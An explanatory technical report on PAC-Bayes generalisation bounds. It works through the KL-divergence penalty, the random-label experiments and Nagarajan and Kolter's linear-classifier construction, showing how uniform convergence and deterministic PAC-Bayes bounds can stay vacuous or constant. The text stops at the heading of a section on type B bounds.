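# Why PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds can remain vacuous even when a learned model generalises well

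## What a PAC-Bayes bound says and when it is vacuous

A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds are one family of these theorems, and Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, then McAllester, proved the first of them in the late 1990s. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Valiant's term for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error, and "Bayes" refers to the bounds' use of two probability distributions over models. Interest grew sharply after 2017, when the theory yielded the first informative error guarantees for large neural networks. But the bounds for such networks are often far too loose. A network that errs on 2% of new images can easily have a PAC-Bayes bound of 60%, or of 99%. We need the exact statement of the bound to tell whether the looseness comes from a poor calculation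 or from the method itself.

### Training error, true error and the gap

In classification, a learner receives m training examples, each an input with its correct label, drawn independently from a distribution D. The training error ê(h) of a model h is the fraction of these examples that it mislabels, and its true error e(h) is the probability that it mislabels a new example from D. The generalisation gap is e(h) − ê(h). We can compute ê(h) but not e(h), because D is unknown.

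The gap between training error and true error is easy to bound for a model fixed before the data arrived. A model with true error e gets all m examples right with probability (1 − e)^m, so if m = 60,000 and e is above 0.005%, the chance of a perfect score is below 5%. This argument fails for a trained model, because the learner picks it for doing well on these very examples, and among enough candidates some model will do well by luck. The traditional fix is to bound the gap for all M candidate models at once. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) shows that, with probability 1 − δ, no model's gap exceeds √(ln(M/δ)/(2m)). The ln M term accounts for choosing among M models. Neural networks have real-valued weights, so M is infinite and the bound is useless as it stands. PAC-Bayes replaces ln M with another quantity.

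### Prior, posterior and the randomised classifier

The learner first fixes a probability distribution P over models without looking at the training data. This is the prior. For a neural network it is usually a Gaussian cloud of weight settings around the random starting weights. After training, the learner chooses a second distribution Q, the posterior, usually a cloud around the trained weights. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but neither distribution has to follow Bayes' rule. The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

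KL(Q‖P) = the average, over models h drawn from Q, of ln(q(h)/p(h)),

where q and p are the two densities. The unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The divergence is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on models to which P gave little weight. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, interprets it as the information gained in specialising from P to Q, which normally comes from the sample.

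The bound covers a randomised (Gibbs) classifier, which draws a new model h from Q for each prediction. Its training error ê(Q) and true error e(Q) are the averages of ê(h) and e(h) over Q. *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) explains that the prior has a small gap between training and true error because it was not fitted to the data, and that the theorem extends this property to every other distribution, with a penalty for distance from the prior.

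### The inequality

Choose a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for all posteriors Q at once,

kl(ê(Q) ‖ e(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality. The small kl on the left compares two error rates as if they were the biases of two coins:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The bound on e(Q) is the largest true error that satisfies the inequality at the observed training error. Finding it generally requires a numerical search. When the training error is zero, however, kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), so e(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−c), where c is the right-hand side of the inequality.

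A simpler and weaker version follows from Pinsker's inequality, 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q‖p):

|e(Q) − ê(Q)| ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))).

Most people remember this square-root form, but Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that it is loosest near zero training error, where modern networks end up. There the kl form gives a bound of about c and the square-root form gives √(c/2), so for c = 0.01 the bounds are about 1% and 7%.

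The logarithmic term matters very little in what follows. Maurer sharpened the right-hand side to (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m. With m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, this reduces the logarithmic term from 14.7 nats to 9.2, whereas the KL divergences of trained networks run to thousands of nats. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the ln(2√m) disappears for a single predictor fixed in advance, but that the PAC-Bayes argument requires it.

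### Where the prior may come from

The prior must not depend on the training sample, but it may depend on D in any way whatever. Both halves of the rule come out of the proof, which is short. Take one model h, fixed in advance. For m ≥ 8, Maurer shows that

E_S[exp(m · kl(ê(h)‖e(h)))] ≤ 2√m,

where E_S is the average over all samples that D might have produced. Now average over models drawn from P as well. P is the same for every sample, so the two averages can change places. The average of exp(m · kl) over P is then a number that varies only with the sample and has a mean of at most 2√m. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ.

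A classical formula of Donsker and Varadhan implies that, for any function f of the model and any Q, the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over P. Setting f = m · kl, using the convexity of kl and dividing by m gives Maurer's version of the inequality. Since Q first enters the proof here, after the sample is drawn, the learner may use the data to choose it by any method.

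Exchanging the two averages is the only step that requires the prior P to be independent of the training data. Suppose we violated this requirement by fitting a lookup table to 60,000 coin-flip labels and using it as both prior and posterior. The training error and the KL divergence would both be zero, so the formula would give an error bound of 0.02% for a classifier whose true error is 50%.

The proof does not restrict how P may depend on D. Alquier gives the example of a prior that favours models with low true error by weighting each model by exp(−β e(h)), for some β > 0. The theorem allows this prior, though nobody can compute it. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, conclude that excessive KL penalties are not inherent to the framework. They arise because a prior chosen without knowledge of D rarely resembles a posterior tuned to low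 training error. In practice, one can learn about D from data that are independent of the sample used in the bound (*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, 2021). A learner may therefore train the prior on one part of the data and evaluate the bound on the rest.

The freedom to choose the prior makes impossibility results hard to prove. A proof that PAC-Bayes fails on some problem has to rule out even the prior that someone who knew the data distribution would choose, not just a Gaussian centred at zero.

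### Nats per example

The table gives the bound for three sizes of KL divergence when m = 60,000, δ = 0.05, and the randomised classifier makes no training errors.

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Nats per example | Bound on true error, kl form | Bound on true error, square-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.083 | 8.0% | 20% |
| 60,000 | 1 | 63% | 71% |
| 600,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 224% |

The number of parameters does not appear in this calculation. The bound depends mainly on the KL divergence divided by m, so doubling both barely changes it. By contrast, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives the standard classical bound as a generalisation gap of order √(p/m) for a model with p parameters. That bound is vacuous once p reaches m, whatever the model has learned.

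Parameters do affect the KL divergence, but only through how precisely the posterior has to specify them. Let the prior be a Gaussian around the starting weights w₀ with variance σ² in each of d directions, and let the posterior be a Gaussian around the trained weights w with variance s². Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)(s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)).

Without the first term, two networks with a million weights each can still have very different bounds. If a network still makes no training errors when s is 0.9σ, the second term is about 10,400 nats and the bound is 16%. If s has to shrink to 0.5σ before the errors vanish, the second term is 318,000 nats and the bound is 99.5%.

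### Vacuous, constant and merely loose

People use "vacuous" loosely. In this report, an error bound is vacuous when it is no better than guessing, and a bound on the gap is vacuous when it is near or above 1. Guessing gives an error of 50% on two equally common classes and 90% on ten, so the 63% bound in the table is vacuous for telling cats from dogs but still barely informative for recognising digits. With two classes and zero training error, the kl form reaches 50% when c = ln 2, or one bit per training example.

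Alquier gives an example of a vacuous bound for a small two-layer network with 100 hidden units. The network takes images of 100 × 100 pixels as input, and each of its weights is either +1 or −1, so there are 2^1,000,100 possible networks. With a uniform prior over them, 10,000 training examples and zero training error, the square-root form limits the error rate to about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, but the formula gives 5.9.) Either value is vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a million examples the limit falls to 0.59, which is still above the 0.5 error rate of a coin flip.

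The kl form never exceeds 1 because the search for the largest admissible true error stops there, so it looks more informative than it is. A bound of 99.995% guarantees only about one correct answer in 22,000, which is no more useful than the 224% beside it in the table.

A bound can also stay constant without being vacuous. If the KL divergence grows in proportion to the sample size, at 0.3 nats per example, the kl form settles at about 26% however much data the learner collects. For two classes, 26% is better than guessing. But if the true gap is shrinking towards zero, the bound fails to account for that shrinkage. This is a much more serious problem than a bound that is merely loose, such as a bound of 8% on a classifier whose true error is 2%.

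### The trouble with a single model

The discussion so far concerns a classifier that redraws its weights for every prediction, which is rarely deployed. Ideally, Q would put all its probability on the one trained network. This works with finitely many models, where Alquier shows that a point mass on h has a KL divergence from P of ln(1/P(h)) nats. Under a continuous prior, any single network has probability zero, so the point mass has no density with respect to P and the KL divergence is infinite. In the Gaussian formula, the divergence grows gradually through the term ln(σ²/s²), which increases without limit as s shrinks to zero.

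Computers store weights in finitely many bits, so the number of possible models is finite, but this does little to make the bound useful. A uniform prior over 32-bit patterns adds 22 nats per weight to the bound's complexity term. For a million weights and 60,000 examples, this comes to 370 nats per example.

The bound first has to cover a noisy version of the trained network. To turn it into a bound on the network itself, one must either require a margin wide enough that the noise doesn't change the network's predictions, or add a term for the change in error that the noise causes. This step is called derandomisation, and it gives a deterministic PAC-Bayes bound. Alquier also gives a version of the theorem for a single model drawn at random from Q, but that model is not the one that training produced.

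The two demands conflict because the noise must be wide to keep the KL divergence small but narrow to keep the noisy network close to the trained one. There may be no width that satisfies both.

### Why random labels made the question urgent

Overparameterised networks, which have many more parameters than training examples, can fit even random labels, but they generalise well when trained on real ones. Model size alone therefore cannot explain why they generalise, so it was natural to try bounds that depend on what the network has learned.

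In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2016) replaced the true labels in standard image datasets with random ones and trained several standard architectures on the result. The networks reached zero training error, with test error no better than chance. They also fitted images made of pure noise. On the original labels, the same architectures reach near-zero training error and low test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is a problem for the classical account. If the networks were effectively a simple class of models, the gap between training and test error would have to be small, so training error on random labels would be high, but it was zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the experiment counts against bounds based on architecture alone but does not rule out bounds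 that use margins, norms or priors.

PAC-Bayes bounds can in principle distinguish a model trained on real labels from one trained on random labels. Every classifier has a true error of exactly 50% on random two-class labels, so the inequality implies that any posterior that fits them perfectly has a KL divergence from the prior of at least ln 2 nats per example, up to the logarithmic term. For 60,000 examples, that is about 41,600 nats. The bound is then vacuous, as it should be. There is no such minimum for real labels. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) measured both cases using one architecture with about 470,000 parameters and 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The KL divergence was 5,144 nats on real labels and 201,131 nats on random labels, even though the classifier still got 11% of the random training labels wrong.

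A derivation can easily lose this difference. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor took a prior much like Alquier's uncomputable one and bounded its divergence from the matching posterior without knowing D. Dziugaite and Roy pointed out in 2018 that, for a given setting of the learning algorithm, the resulting bound is the same for every D. At settings that overfit random labels, the bound must therefore be large for real labels as well. It is loose there, because Dziugaite and Roy found that networks at those settings do not overfit real data.

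## A linear classifier that generalises while uniform convergence fails

Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor's bound may be loose only because its derivation dropped something that a better one would have kept. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a learning problem where no such refinement helps. A linear classifier makes no training errors and almost none on new data, yet every uniform convergence bound on its generalisation gap is near 1.

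A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training error and true error, in both directions, for every model in a class at once. Alquier's bound for M candidate models becomes two-sided if we replace M with 2M. Such a bound holds however the learner picks its model from the class, but it also has to cover models that the learner would never pick. After the random-label experiments, the natural remedy was to shrink the class to the models that training produces, for example those whose weights have stayed close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that even shrinking the class as far as possible can fail.

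### The data and the learner

Each input has two blocks of coordinates. The first block, x₁, has K coordinates, where K is small, and it carries the class. The second block, x₂, has D coordinates of pure noise, where D is much larger than m. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and given the label,

x₁ = 2yu, with ‖u‖ = 1/√m,

x₂ ~ N(0, (32/D)·I).

The vector u is fixed, so x₁ takes only two values, 2u for one class and −2u for the other. Each noise coordinate is tiny, but there are so many that the squared length of x₂ is close to 32. The squared length of x₁ is only 4/m, so an input is almost entirely noise. Even so, anyone who knew u could classify every input correctly from the first K coordinates.

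The classifier has weights w = (w₁, w₂) and predicts the sign of h(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. The weights start at zero, and the learner takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase y·h(x) on each training example. The gradient of y·h(x) is y·x whatever the current weights are, so the order of the examples and the batch size make no difference. The learner always ends up with

w₁ = 2mu,

w₂ = Σ y·x₂, summed over the training examples.

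The m contributions to w₁ all point the same way and add up, while those to w₂ point in unrelated directions. This makes w₂ a long random vector that still contains the noise from every training example.

### Training points, fresh points and noise-negated points

Let m = 1,000 and D = 1.6 million, which gives the classifier 1,600 weights per training example. The margin of a point is y·h(x), and a negative margin means a mistake. The first block always contributes y·w₁·x₁ = 4m‖u‖² = 4. The rest of the margin depends on how the point's noise aligns with w₂.

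For a training point, w₂ includes the point's own noise vector, whose dot product with itself is about 32. The noise of the other 999 examples adds a random term with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(m/D) = 0.8. The margin is therefore about 36, or 45 standard deviations from zero, so the classifier gets every training point right.

The noise in a fresh point is independent of w₂, so only the random term remains. The margin has mean 4 and standard deviation 0.8. The classifier makes a mistake only when the margin falls five standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 3 times in 10 million.

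The noise-negated dataset S′ is the training set S with the sign of every noise coordinate reversed and x₁ and the labels unchanged. On S′, the memorised noise counts against the correct label, so the margin is 4 − 32 = −28 and the classifier gets all 1,000 points wrong.

| Type of point | Signal | Memorised noise | Typical margin | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | +32 | 36 | 0 |
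| Fresh | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.00003% |
| Noise-negated | 4 | −32 | −28 | 100% |

S′ is as likely a training set as S, because a Gaussian centred at zero is symmetric and −x₂ is therefore exactly as likely as x₂. Training on S′ would have given the weights (2mu, −w₂). That classifier does just as well on fresh data but misclassifies every point of S.

### The tightest possible uniform bound

A uniform convergence bound gets smaller as the class of models shrinks, so Nagarajan and Kolter defined the smallest class that could still be of use. Start with all the training sets of size m that the distribution might produce. Discard some of them, with total probability at most δ, since the bound may fail that often. Call the remaining collection 𝒮, and let ℋ contain only the models that the learner outputs on training sets in 𝒮. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound, ε_unif, is the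 smallest number for which some choice of 𝒮 satisfies

|e(h) − ê_S(h)| ≤ ε_unif for every model h in ℋ and every dataset S in 𝒮,

where ê_S(h) is the error of h on S.

The definition is deliberately permissive, allowing 𝒮 to be chosen with complete knowledge of the data distribution and the learner. Shrinking ℋ any further would remove models that the learner outputs on training sets the bound must cover. Bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, Rademacher complexity or covering numbers can't be smaller than ε_unif, so a lower limit on ε_unif also applies to them.

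Their Theorem 3.1 gives such a limit. Take any ε > 0 and any δ < 1/4, and let D be large enough, of order m ln(m/δ) and m ln(1/ε). Then the learner's generalisation gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, while

ε_unif ≥ 1 − ε.

The bound remains nearly vacuous even if we keep only models with a small true error, at most ε.

The constants in the proof are very conservative. They require D ≥ 1,152·m·ln(6m/δ), which is about 15 million for m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. At D = 1.6 million, the proof's inequality only bounds the true error by about 1, whereas the direct calculation above gives 3 in 10 million. The failure therefore begins at a much smaller D than the theorem requires.

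### Why discarding training sets does not help

We cannot discard S′ as a rare dataset, because the definition allows only one discarded collection, shared by all the models. For any one model, such bad datasets are extremely rare. If we fix the trained classifier and draw 1,000 fresh points, the chance that it gets all of them wrong is about 1 in 10^6,500. But each model has its own bad datasets, and together these include almost every dataset, because practically every dataset is the noise-negated twin of some other training set, and the model trained on that other set misclassifies every point in the twin.

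The proof turns this into a sum of probabilities. Fix any choice of 𝒮 and draw a training set S. Four things could go wrong:

- S is among the discarded datasets. The probability is at most δ.
- S′ is among the discarded datasets. The probability is again at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The classifier trained on S has a true error above ε. The probability is at most δ.
- This classifier gets some point of S′ right. The margin calculation limits the probability to 2δ/3.

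The sum is less than 4δ, which is below 1 when δ < 1/4, so there is at least one training set for which none of the four events happens. The model learned from this set belongs to ℋ and has a true error of at most ε. The set's noise-negated twin belongs to 𝒮, and the model's error on the twin is 1. The bound must cover the gap between these two errors, so it is at least 1 − ε. This argument works for every 𝒮, so no choice of which training sets to discard can avoid the result.

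In the worked example, the last two events almost never happen. With δ = 0.01, at least about 98% of training sets remain, along with their twins.

Nagarajan introduces the argument with an even simpler learner. Inputs are Gaussian in any number of dimensions, and some rule h* gives the true labels. The learner outputs h*, except that it mislabels the exact negation of each of the m training inputs. These m points have probability zero, so the training error and the true error are both zero. But the negated inputs with their correct labels are as likely a dataset as the original, and the learner gets all of them wrong, so the best uniform convergence bound is exactly 1. The learner is artificial, but it shows the conditions the proof depends on. The model must err on a region that has tiny probability and depends on the training set, and that region must contain another plausible dataset.

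The classifier's error on S′ far exceeds its true error. This gap is harmless in practice, where the concern is that true error will exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument would not apply to a bound that limited only this excess. They add that making the existing techniques purely one-sided is difficult, and they extend the theorem to deterministic PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually take a one-sided form.

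### Three attempts to save uniform convergence

Many published bounds vary with the model. For instance, a bound proportional to ‖w‖/√m is smaller for models with smaller weights. This doesn't help here, because the bound for a model must still hold on every dataset in 𝒮, including the twin of the model's own training set. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that for all but a small fraction of training sets, of order δ, the bound for the trained model is at least 1 − ε.

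A standard uniform convergence bound for linear classifiers, based on Rademacher complexity (a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels), is proportional to ‖w‖/(γ√m), where γ is the margin on the training data. In the construction, ‖w₁‖² = 4m and ‖w₂‖² is about 32m, so ‖w‖ is about 6√m. The √m cancels, so the bound does not depend on m. With the usual constants and γ = 36, it is about 1.9.

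Instead of counting mistakes, theorists often bound a margin loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to γ. The true margin loss is never smaller than the true error, so an upper bound on it also limits the error. Theorem 3.1 covers every γ up to 1. The training margins are wide enough to try a larger γ, but fresh points have margins of only about 4. At γ = 36 their average margin loss is 0.89, and no valid bound on it can be lower. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no γ yields an error guarantee below 1/2 with the required probability of 1 − δ.

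The linear classifier has a wide gap between its margins on training data and on fresh data. This pattern is called "pseudo-overfitting", meaning that the real-valued output has bumps around the training points although the decisions on fresh data remain good. The proof counts misclassified points and doesn't rely on the size of the margins, so it also applies to bounds that don't use margins.

This result is consistent with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's classical theorem that, in two-class problems, a class of models is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds for it. "Learnable" there means that some learner comes close to the best model in the class under every possible distribution. The learner here only has to succeed under one, so it can do so without uniform convergence.

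Nagarajan and Kolter sketch a distribution on which every learner would fail. It puts half its probability on the original data and spreads the other half evenly over m particular points with reversed labels. Some model in ℋ has memorised those points and has error at most ε/2. A training sample of m examples typically omits at least a quarter of the points, and the learner mislabels about half of those, so its error is at least 1/16.

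### The usual PAC-Bayes recipe on the same example

Nagarajan and Kolter do not calculate what a standard PAC-Bayes bound would give here, but the calculation is short using the formulas from the previous section. Let the posterior be a Gaussian of width σ in every direction, centred on the trained weights (2mu, w₂). Let the prior have the same width and be centred on (2mu, 0). This choice is generous because it includes the exact direction that separates the classes. The theorem permits it because the prior may depend on the data distribution.

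With equal widths, only the first term of the Gaussian KL formula remains:

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w₂‖²/(2σ²) ≈ 16m/σ².

This is 16/σ² nats per example at any sample size. The random weights also add noise with standard deviation σ‖x‖, or about 5.7σ, to the classifier's output at each point. Comparing this noise with the margins of 36 and 4 gives the error rates of the randomised classifier. The table uses m = 1,000, D = 1.6 million, δ = 0.05 and the kl form of the bound.

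| Width σ | KL(Q‖P) in nats | Training error of randomised classifier | True error of randomised classifier | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600,000 | 0 | 0.002% | 100% |
| 1 | 16,000 | almost 0 | 24% | 99.99999% |
| 5 | 640 | 10% | 44% | 65% |
| 10 | 160 | 26% | 47% | 55% |

No width brings the bound below chance. Its lowest value is about 53%, at a width in the low twenties.

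The table also shows why widening the noise doesn't work. At σ = 0.1 the randomised classifier is still nearly as accurate as the trained one, but the KL divergence is 1,600 nats per example. Reducing it to 1 nat per example requires σ = 4, at which the noise disturbs the margins with a standard deviation of about 23. Memorisation has given the training points margins of 36, which partly protect them, but new points have margins of only 4. Even at σ = 1, the randomised classifier makes almost no training errors but gets 24% of new points wrong, so it has a real generalisation gap although the trained classifier at its centre has almost none. The amount of noise that the training error tolerates is therefore a poor guide to choosing σ.

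A better prior would hardly change these numbers. For a given family of posteriors, the prior with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the posteriors over all possible training sets. Here it is a Gaussian with the same centre and, in the noise coordinates, a variance of σ² + 0.02. At σ = 1, this prior reduces the average divergence from 16,000 nats to about 15,840.

If we centre the posterior on (2mu, 0) as well, with σ = 0.1, it coincides with the prior and the KL divergence is zero. This randomised classifier makes almost no errors, and its bound is 1.1%, so the PAC-Bayes inequality can give a tight bound for this data distribution. But the bound applies to a classifier that contains none of the memorised noise, and we need a further argument to draw conclusions about the classifier that the learner produced. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy,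 2019) gives arguments of this kind, which bound a trained model's error through a surrogate predictor.

The calculation covers only Gaussian posteriors centred on the trained weights with equal width in all directions, so it doesn't rule out a better choice of posterior. Nagarajan and Kolter's proof for deterministic PAC-Bayes bounds allows any prior and any posterior.

### How far a constructed example reaches

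The linear classifier proves that a model can generalise even when no uniform convergence bound can show it, however refined the bound and however well chosen the class of models. Before 2019 it was reasonable to hope that such cases did not exist, yet this one involves about the simplest kind of model there is. The example does not show how often uniform convergence fails on real problems, because Nagarajan and Kolter chose the numbers to make it fail.

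The proof requires the memorised term of 32 to exceed the signal of 4, so that the classifier gets the noise-negated points wrong. It also requires the random term 32√(m/D) to stay well below 4, so that the classifier still works on fresh data. If the noise had variance 2/D instead of 32/D, the noise-negated points would have a margin of +2, so the classifier would get them right and the proof would fail.

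The data distribution also changes with the sample size, since ‖u‖ = 1/√m. If we kept u at its length for 1,000 examples and collected more data, the signal would grow in proportion to m while the memorised term stayed at 32. The two would be equal at 8,000 examples, and beyond that the classifier would get most noise-negated points right. The theorem therefore describes a different learning problem for each m, so it doesn't show that the bound stays near 1 on a fixed problem as m grows.

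If u shrinks as the construction prescribes and D stays fixed, the true error rises with more data. With 10,000 examples and D = 1.6 million, the random term has a standard deviation of 2.5 and the error is about 5.7%. Real learners don't behave like this, and Nagarajan and Kolter regard this rise as a minor artefact of having the learner recover the class boundary exactly. If the learner had to estimate the boundary from the K informative coordinates, this would add an error of order √(K/m). For large enough D, the added error would outweigh the error from the noise, and the total would fall as m grows.

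Nagarajan and Kolter prove the same result for a nonlinear model, an infinitely wide network with exponential activations in which gradient descent trains only the output weights. The number of noise coordinates now needs to grow only like ln m, so it can be far smaller than the number of examples, m. After training, each example (x, y) contributes y·exp(‖(z + x)/2‖²) to the network's output at a point z. Each point in the bad dataset keeps the noise of a training example but reverses its signal and label. The shared noise makes that training example's contribution larger than all the others combined, so the network gives the point the training example's label, which is now wrong. Nagarajan and Kolter also observed the pattern in experiments with an ordinary ReLU network, but did not prove it.

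All these models are trained with plain gradient descent. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

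## Proof that deterministic PAC-Bayes bounds stay constant on the same example

In an appendix, Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the failure of two-sided uniform convergence also affects PAC-Bayes bounds, for the two standard ways of converting such a bound to cover a single model. This is puzzling because PAC-Bayes bounds are usually one-sided: they state that true error is at most training error plus B. On the noise-negated dataset S′, a one-sided bound holds even with B = 0, because the linear classifier misclassifies every point there.

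### The kl inequality limits both directions

The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality has the form kl(ê_S(Q) ‖ e(Q)) ≤ c(Q), where c(Q) is the KL divergence plus a logarithmic term, divided by m − 1.

The kl on the left is large whenever the two error rates are far apart, whichever is larger. If a randomised classifier has a training error of 5% and c(Q) is 0.01, its true error must lie between 2.5% and 8.7%. People report the 8.7% and ignore the 2.5% because they want to know how high the true error could be.

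The ignored half of the inequality, which limits the true error from below, also constrains the KL divergence. Suppose that Q errs on every example of some dataset but has a true error of only 1%. Then the left-hand side is kl(1‖0.01) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6. If the inequality holds on that dataset, KL(Q‖P) must be at least about 4.6 nats per example. But KL(Q‖P) depends only on P and Q, so it is just as large when we evaluate the bound on any other dataset, including the real training set. Switching to a version of the theorem without the lower limit doesn't help, because its penalty is the same KL divergence.

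This reasoning applies to a randomised classifier that fails on S′, but we know only that the trained classifier h fails there. Whether the posterior around h must also fail depends on how the conversion relates the two.

### Type A: adding the change in error

The first conversion, type A, chooses a posterior Q_h for each classifier h, typically a cloud centred on h, and adds two correction terms:

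Δ(h, Q, D) = |e(h) − e(Q)|,

Δ(h, Q, S) = |ê_S(h) − ê_S(Q)|.

Here D is the data distribution. The terms are the changes in true error and in training error that the noise causes. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap of h is

e(h) − ê_S(h) ≤ √(2c) + 2c + Δ(h, Q_h, D) + Δ(h, Q_h, S), where c = c(Q_h).

Nagarajan lists as examples a 2003 bound by McAllester, a 2017 bound by Neyshabur and colleagues, and his own earlier bound with Kolter. In practice Δ(h, Q, D) is unknown, so a usable bound has to replace it with a provable limit on how the model responds to noise. The impossibility proof holds even if the bound uses the exact value.

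We evaluate this expression for the Gaussian posteriors of the previous section, again with 1,000 examples, 1.6 million noise coordinates and δ = 0.05. The table uses the real training set, not S′.

| Width σ | √(2c) + 2c | Change in true error | Change in training error | Type A bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,260 | 0.00002 | 0 | 3,260 |
| 1 | 37.7 | 0.24 | almost 0 | 38 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 2.99 |
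| 10 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.15 |

The total never falls below about 1.15, although the true gap is 3 in 10 million. As the noise widens, the KL divergence becomes negligible, but the randomised classifier approaches random guessing and each correction term approaches 1/2. The expression √(2c) + 2c is looser than Pinsker's √(c/2), but using Pinsker's expression instead lowers the minimum only to 1.02.

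### Theorem J.1 and its proof

The table covers one family of posteriors and one prior. Nagarajan and Kolter define the best type A bound, here called ε_A, much as they defined ε_unif. We can again choose the collection 𝒮, and hence the class ℋ. We can also choose the best prior for the data distribution, and then the most favourable Q_h for each h in ℋ. The bound ε_A must be at least as large as the type A expression for every h in ℋ and every S in 𝒮.

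Theorem J.1 concerns any learner whose training error is at most ε̂ with probability 1 − δ, and whose generalisation gap is at most ε_gen with probability 1 − δ. It states that

ε_A ≥ e^(−3/2) · ε_unif(3δ) − (1 − e^(−3/2)) · (ε̂ + ε_gen),

where ε_unif(3δ) is the tightest uniform convergence bound when we may discard training sets with total probability 3δ. The extra 2δ removes the training sets on which the learner fits poorly or generalises poorly.

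Let h be any remaining classifier and S any remaining dataset, not necessarily the one that produced h. Let a = ê_S(Q_h) be the noisy classifier's error on S and b = e(Q_h) its true error.

We first bound b. The true error of h is at most ε̂ + ε_gen, and the noise changes it by Δ(h, Q_h, D), which is at most ε_A. Hence

b ≤ ε̂ + ε_gen + ε_A.

The aim is to limit how far the error of h on S can exceed its true error. Replacing h by its noisy version costs the two correction terms:

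ê_S(h) − e(h) ≤ (a − b) + Δ(h, Q_h, D) + Δ(h, Q_h, S).

It remains to control a − b, and the proof splits on whether a exceeds e^(3/2) · b, which is about 4.48b.

Suppose first that it does not. Then a − b ≤ 3.48b, and we already have a limit on b. The two correction terms together are at most ε_A, so

ê_S(h) − e(h) ≤ 3.48(ε̂ + ε_gen) + 4.48ε_A.

Now suppose that a is larger than 4.48b. The noisy classifier does much worse on S than on new data, and the kl inequality makes this expensive. The first term of kl(a‖b) is a·ln(a/b), which is more than 3a/2. The second term, (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), is at least −(a − b), because ln x ≥ 1 − 1/x. Therefore

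c ≥ kl(a‖b) ≥ 3a/2 − (a − b) ≥ a/2 ≥ (a − b)/2.

This gives a − b ≤ 2c. The type A expression includes 2c and both correction terms, so ê_S(h) − e(h) ≤ ε_A.

The bound from the first case is the weaker of the two, so it holds for every remaining h and S. In the other direction, e(h) − ê_S(h) is at most ε_A by construction, so the same bound applies to the absolute difference between the two errors. The largest such difference is at least ε_unif(3δ), and dividing by e^(3/2) gives the theorem.

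For the linear classifier, the training error is zero, the gap is at most ε, and ε_unif(3δ) ≥ 1 − ε by Theorem 3.1, provided that δ < 1/12 and there are enough noise coordinates. The corollary simplifies to

ε_A ≥ e^(−3/2) − ε.

For ε = 0.01 this is about 0.21. The limit is the same for every sample size, while the true gap is at most 0.01. A bound of 0.21 on the gap would be constant but not vacuous.

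The proof applies the kl inequality to S, so the inequality has to hold on every dataset in 𝒮. The definition leaves this condition implicit. We can enforce it by also discarding the training sets where the inequality fails, which have total probability at most δ. This changes the requirement on δ from 1/12 to 1/16 at worst.

### The limit for type A is really close to 1

The figure of 0.21 reflects the method of proof more than the example. Take h together with its noise-negated dataset S′. By Pinsker's inequality, a − b is at most √(c/2), which is smaller than the √(2c) in the type A expression. The error of h on S′ therefore exceeds its true error by no more than ε_A. The excess is at least 1 − ε, so

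ε_A ≥ 1 − ε,

or 0.99 instead of 0.21. Nagarajan and Kolter do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definition in one step.

Their longer argument has one advantage, which is that it never uses the √(2c) term. It therefore also covers a sharper form of the bound, √(2·ê_S(Q)·c) + 2c, which shrinks to 2c when the noisy classifier makes no training errors. Even for that form, 0.21 is far too low. On S′, the 2c and the two correction terms add up to at least

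2kl(a‖b) + (b − ε) + (1 − a).

The smallest value over all possible error rates is 0.94 − ε, at a = 0.58 and b = 0.46. No noise gives a smaller value, because any noise that brings a and b close together changes the errors of h by nearly 1 in total.

Like Theorem J.1, these limits pair h with S′ instead of the set h was trained on, so one could object that nobody evaluates a bound on such a pair. This objection does not apply to the limits for the second conversion.

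### Type B: letting the margin absorb the noise

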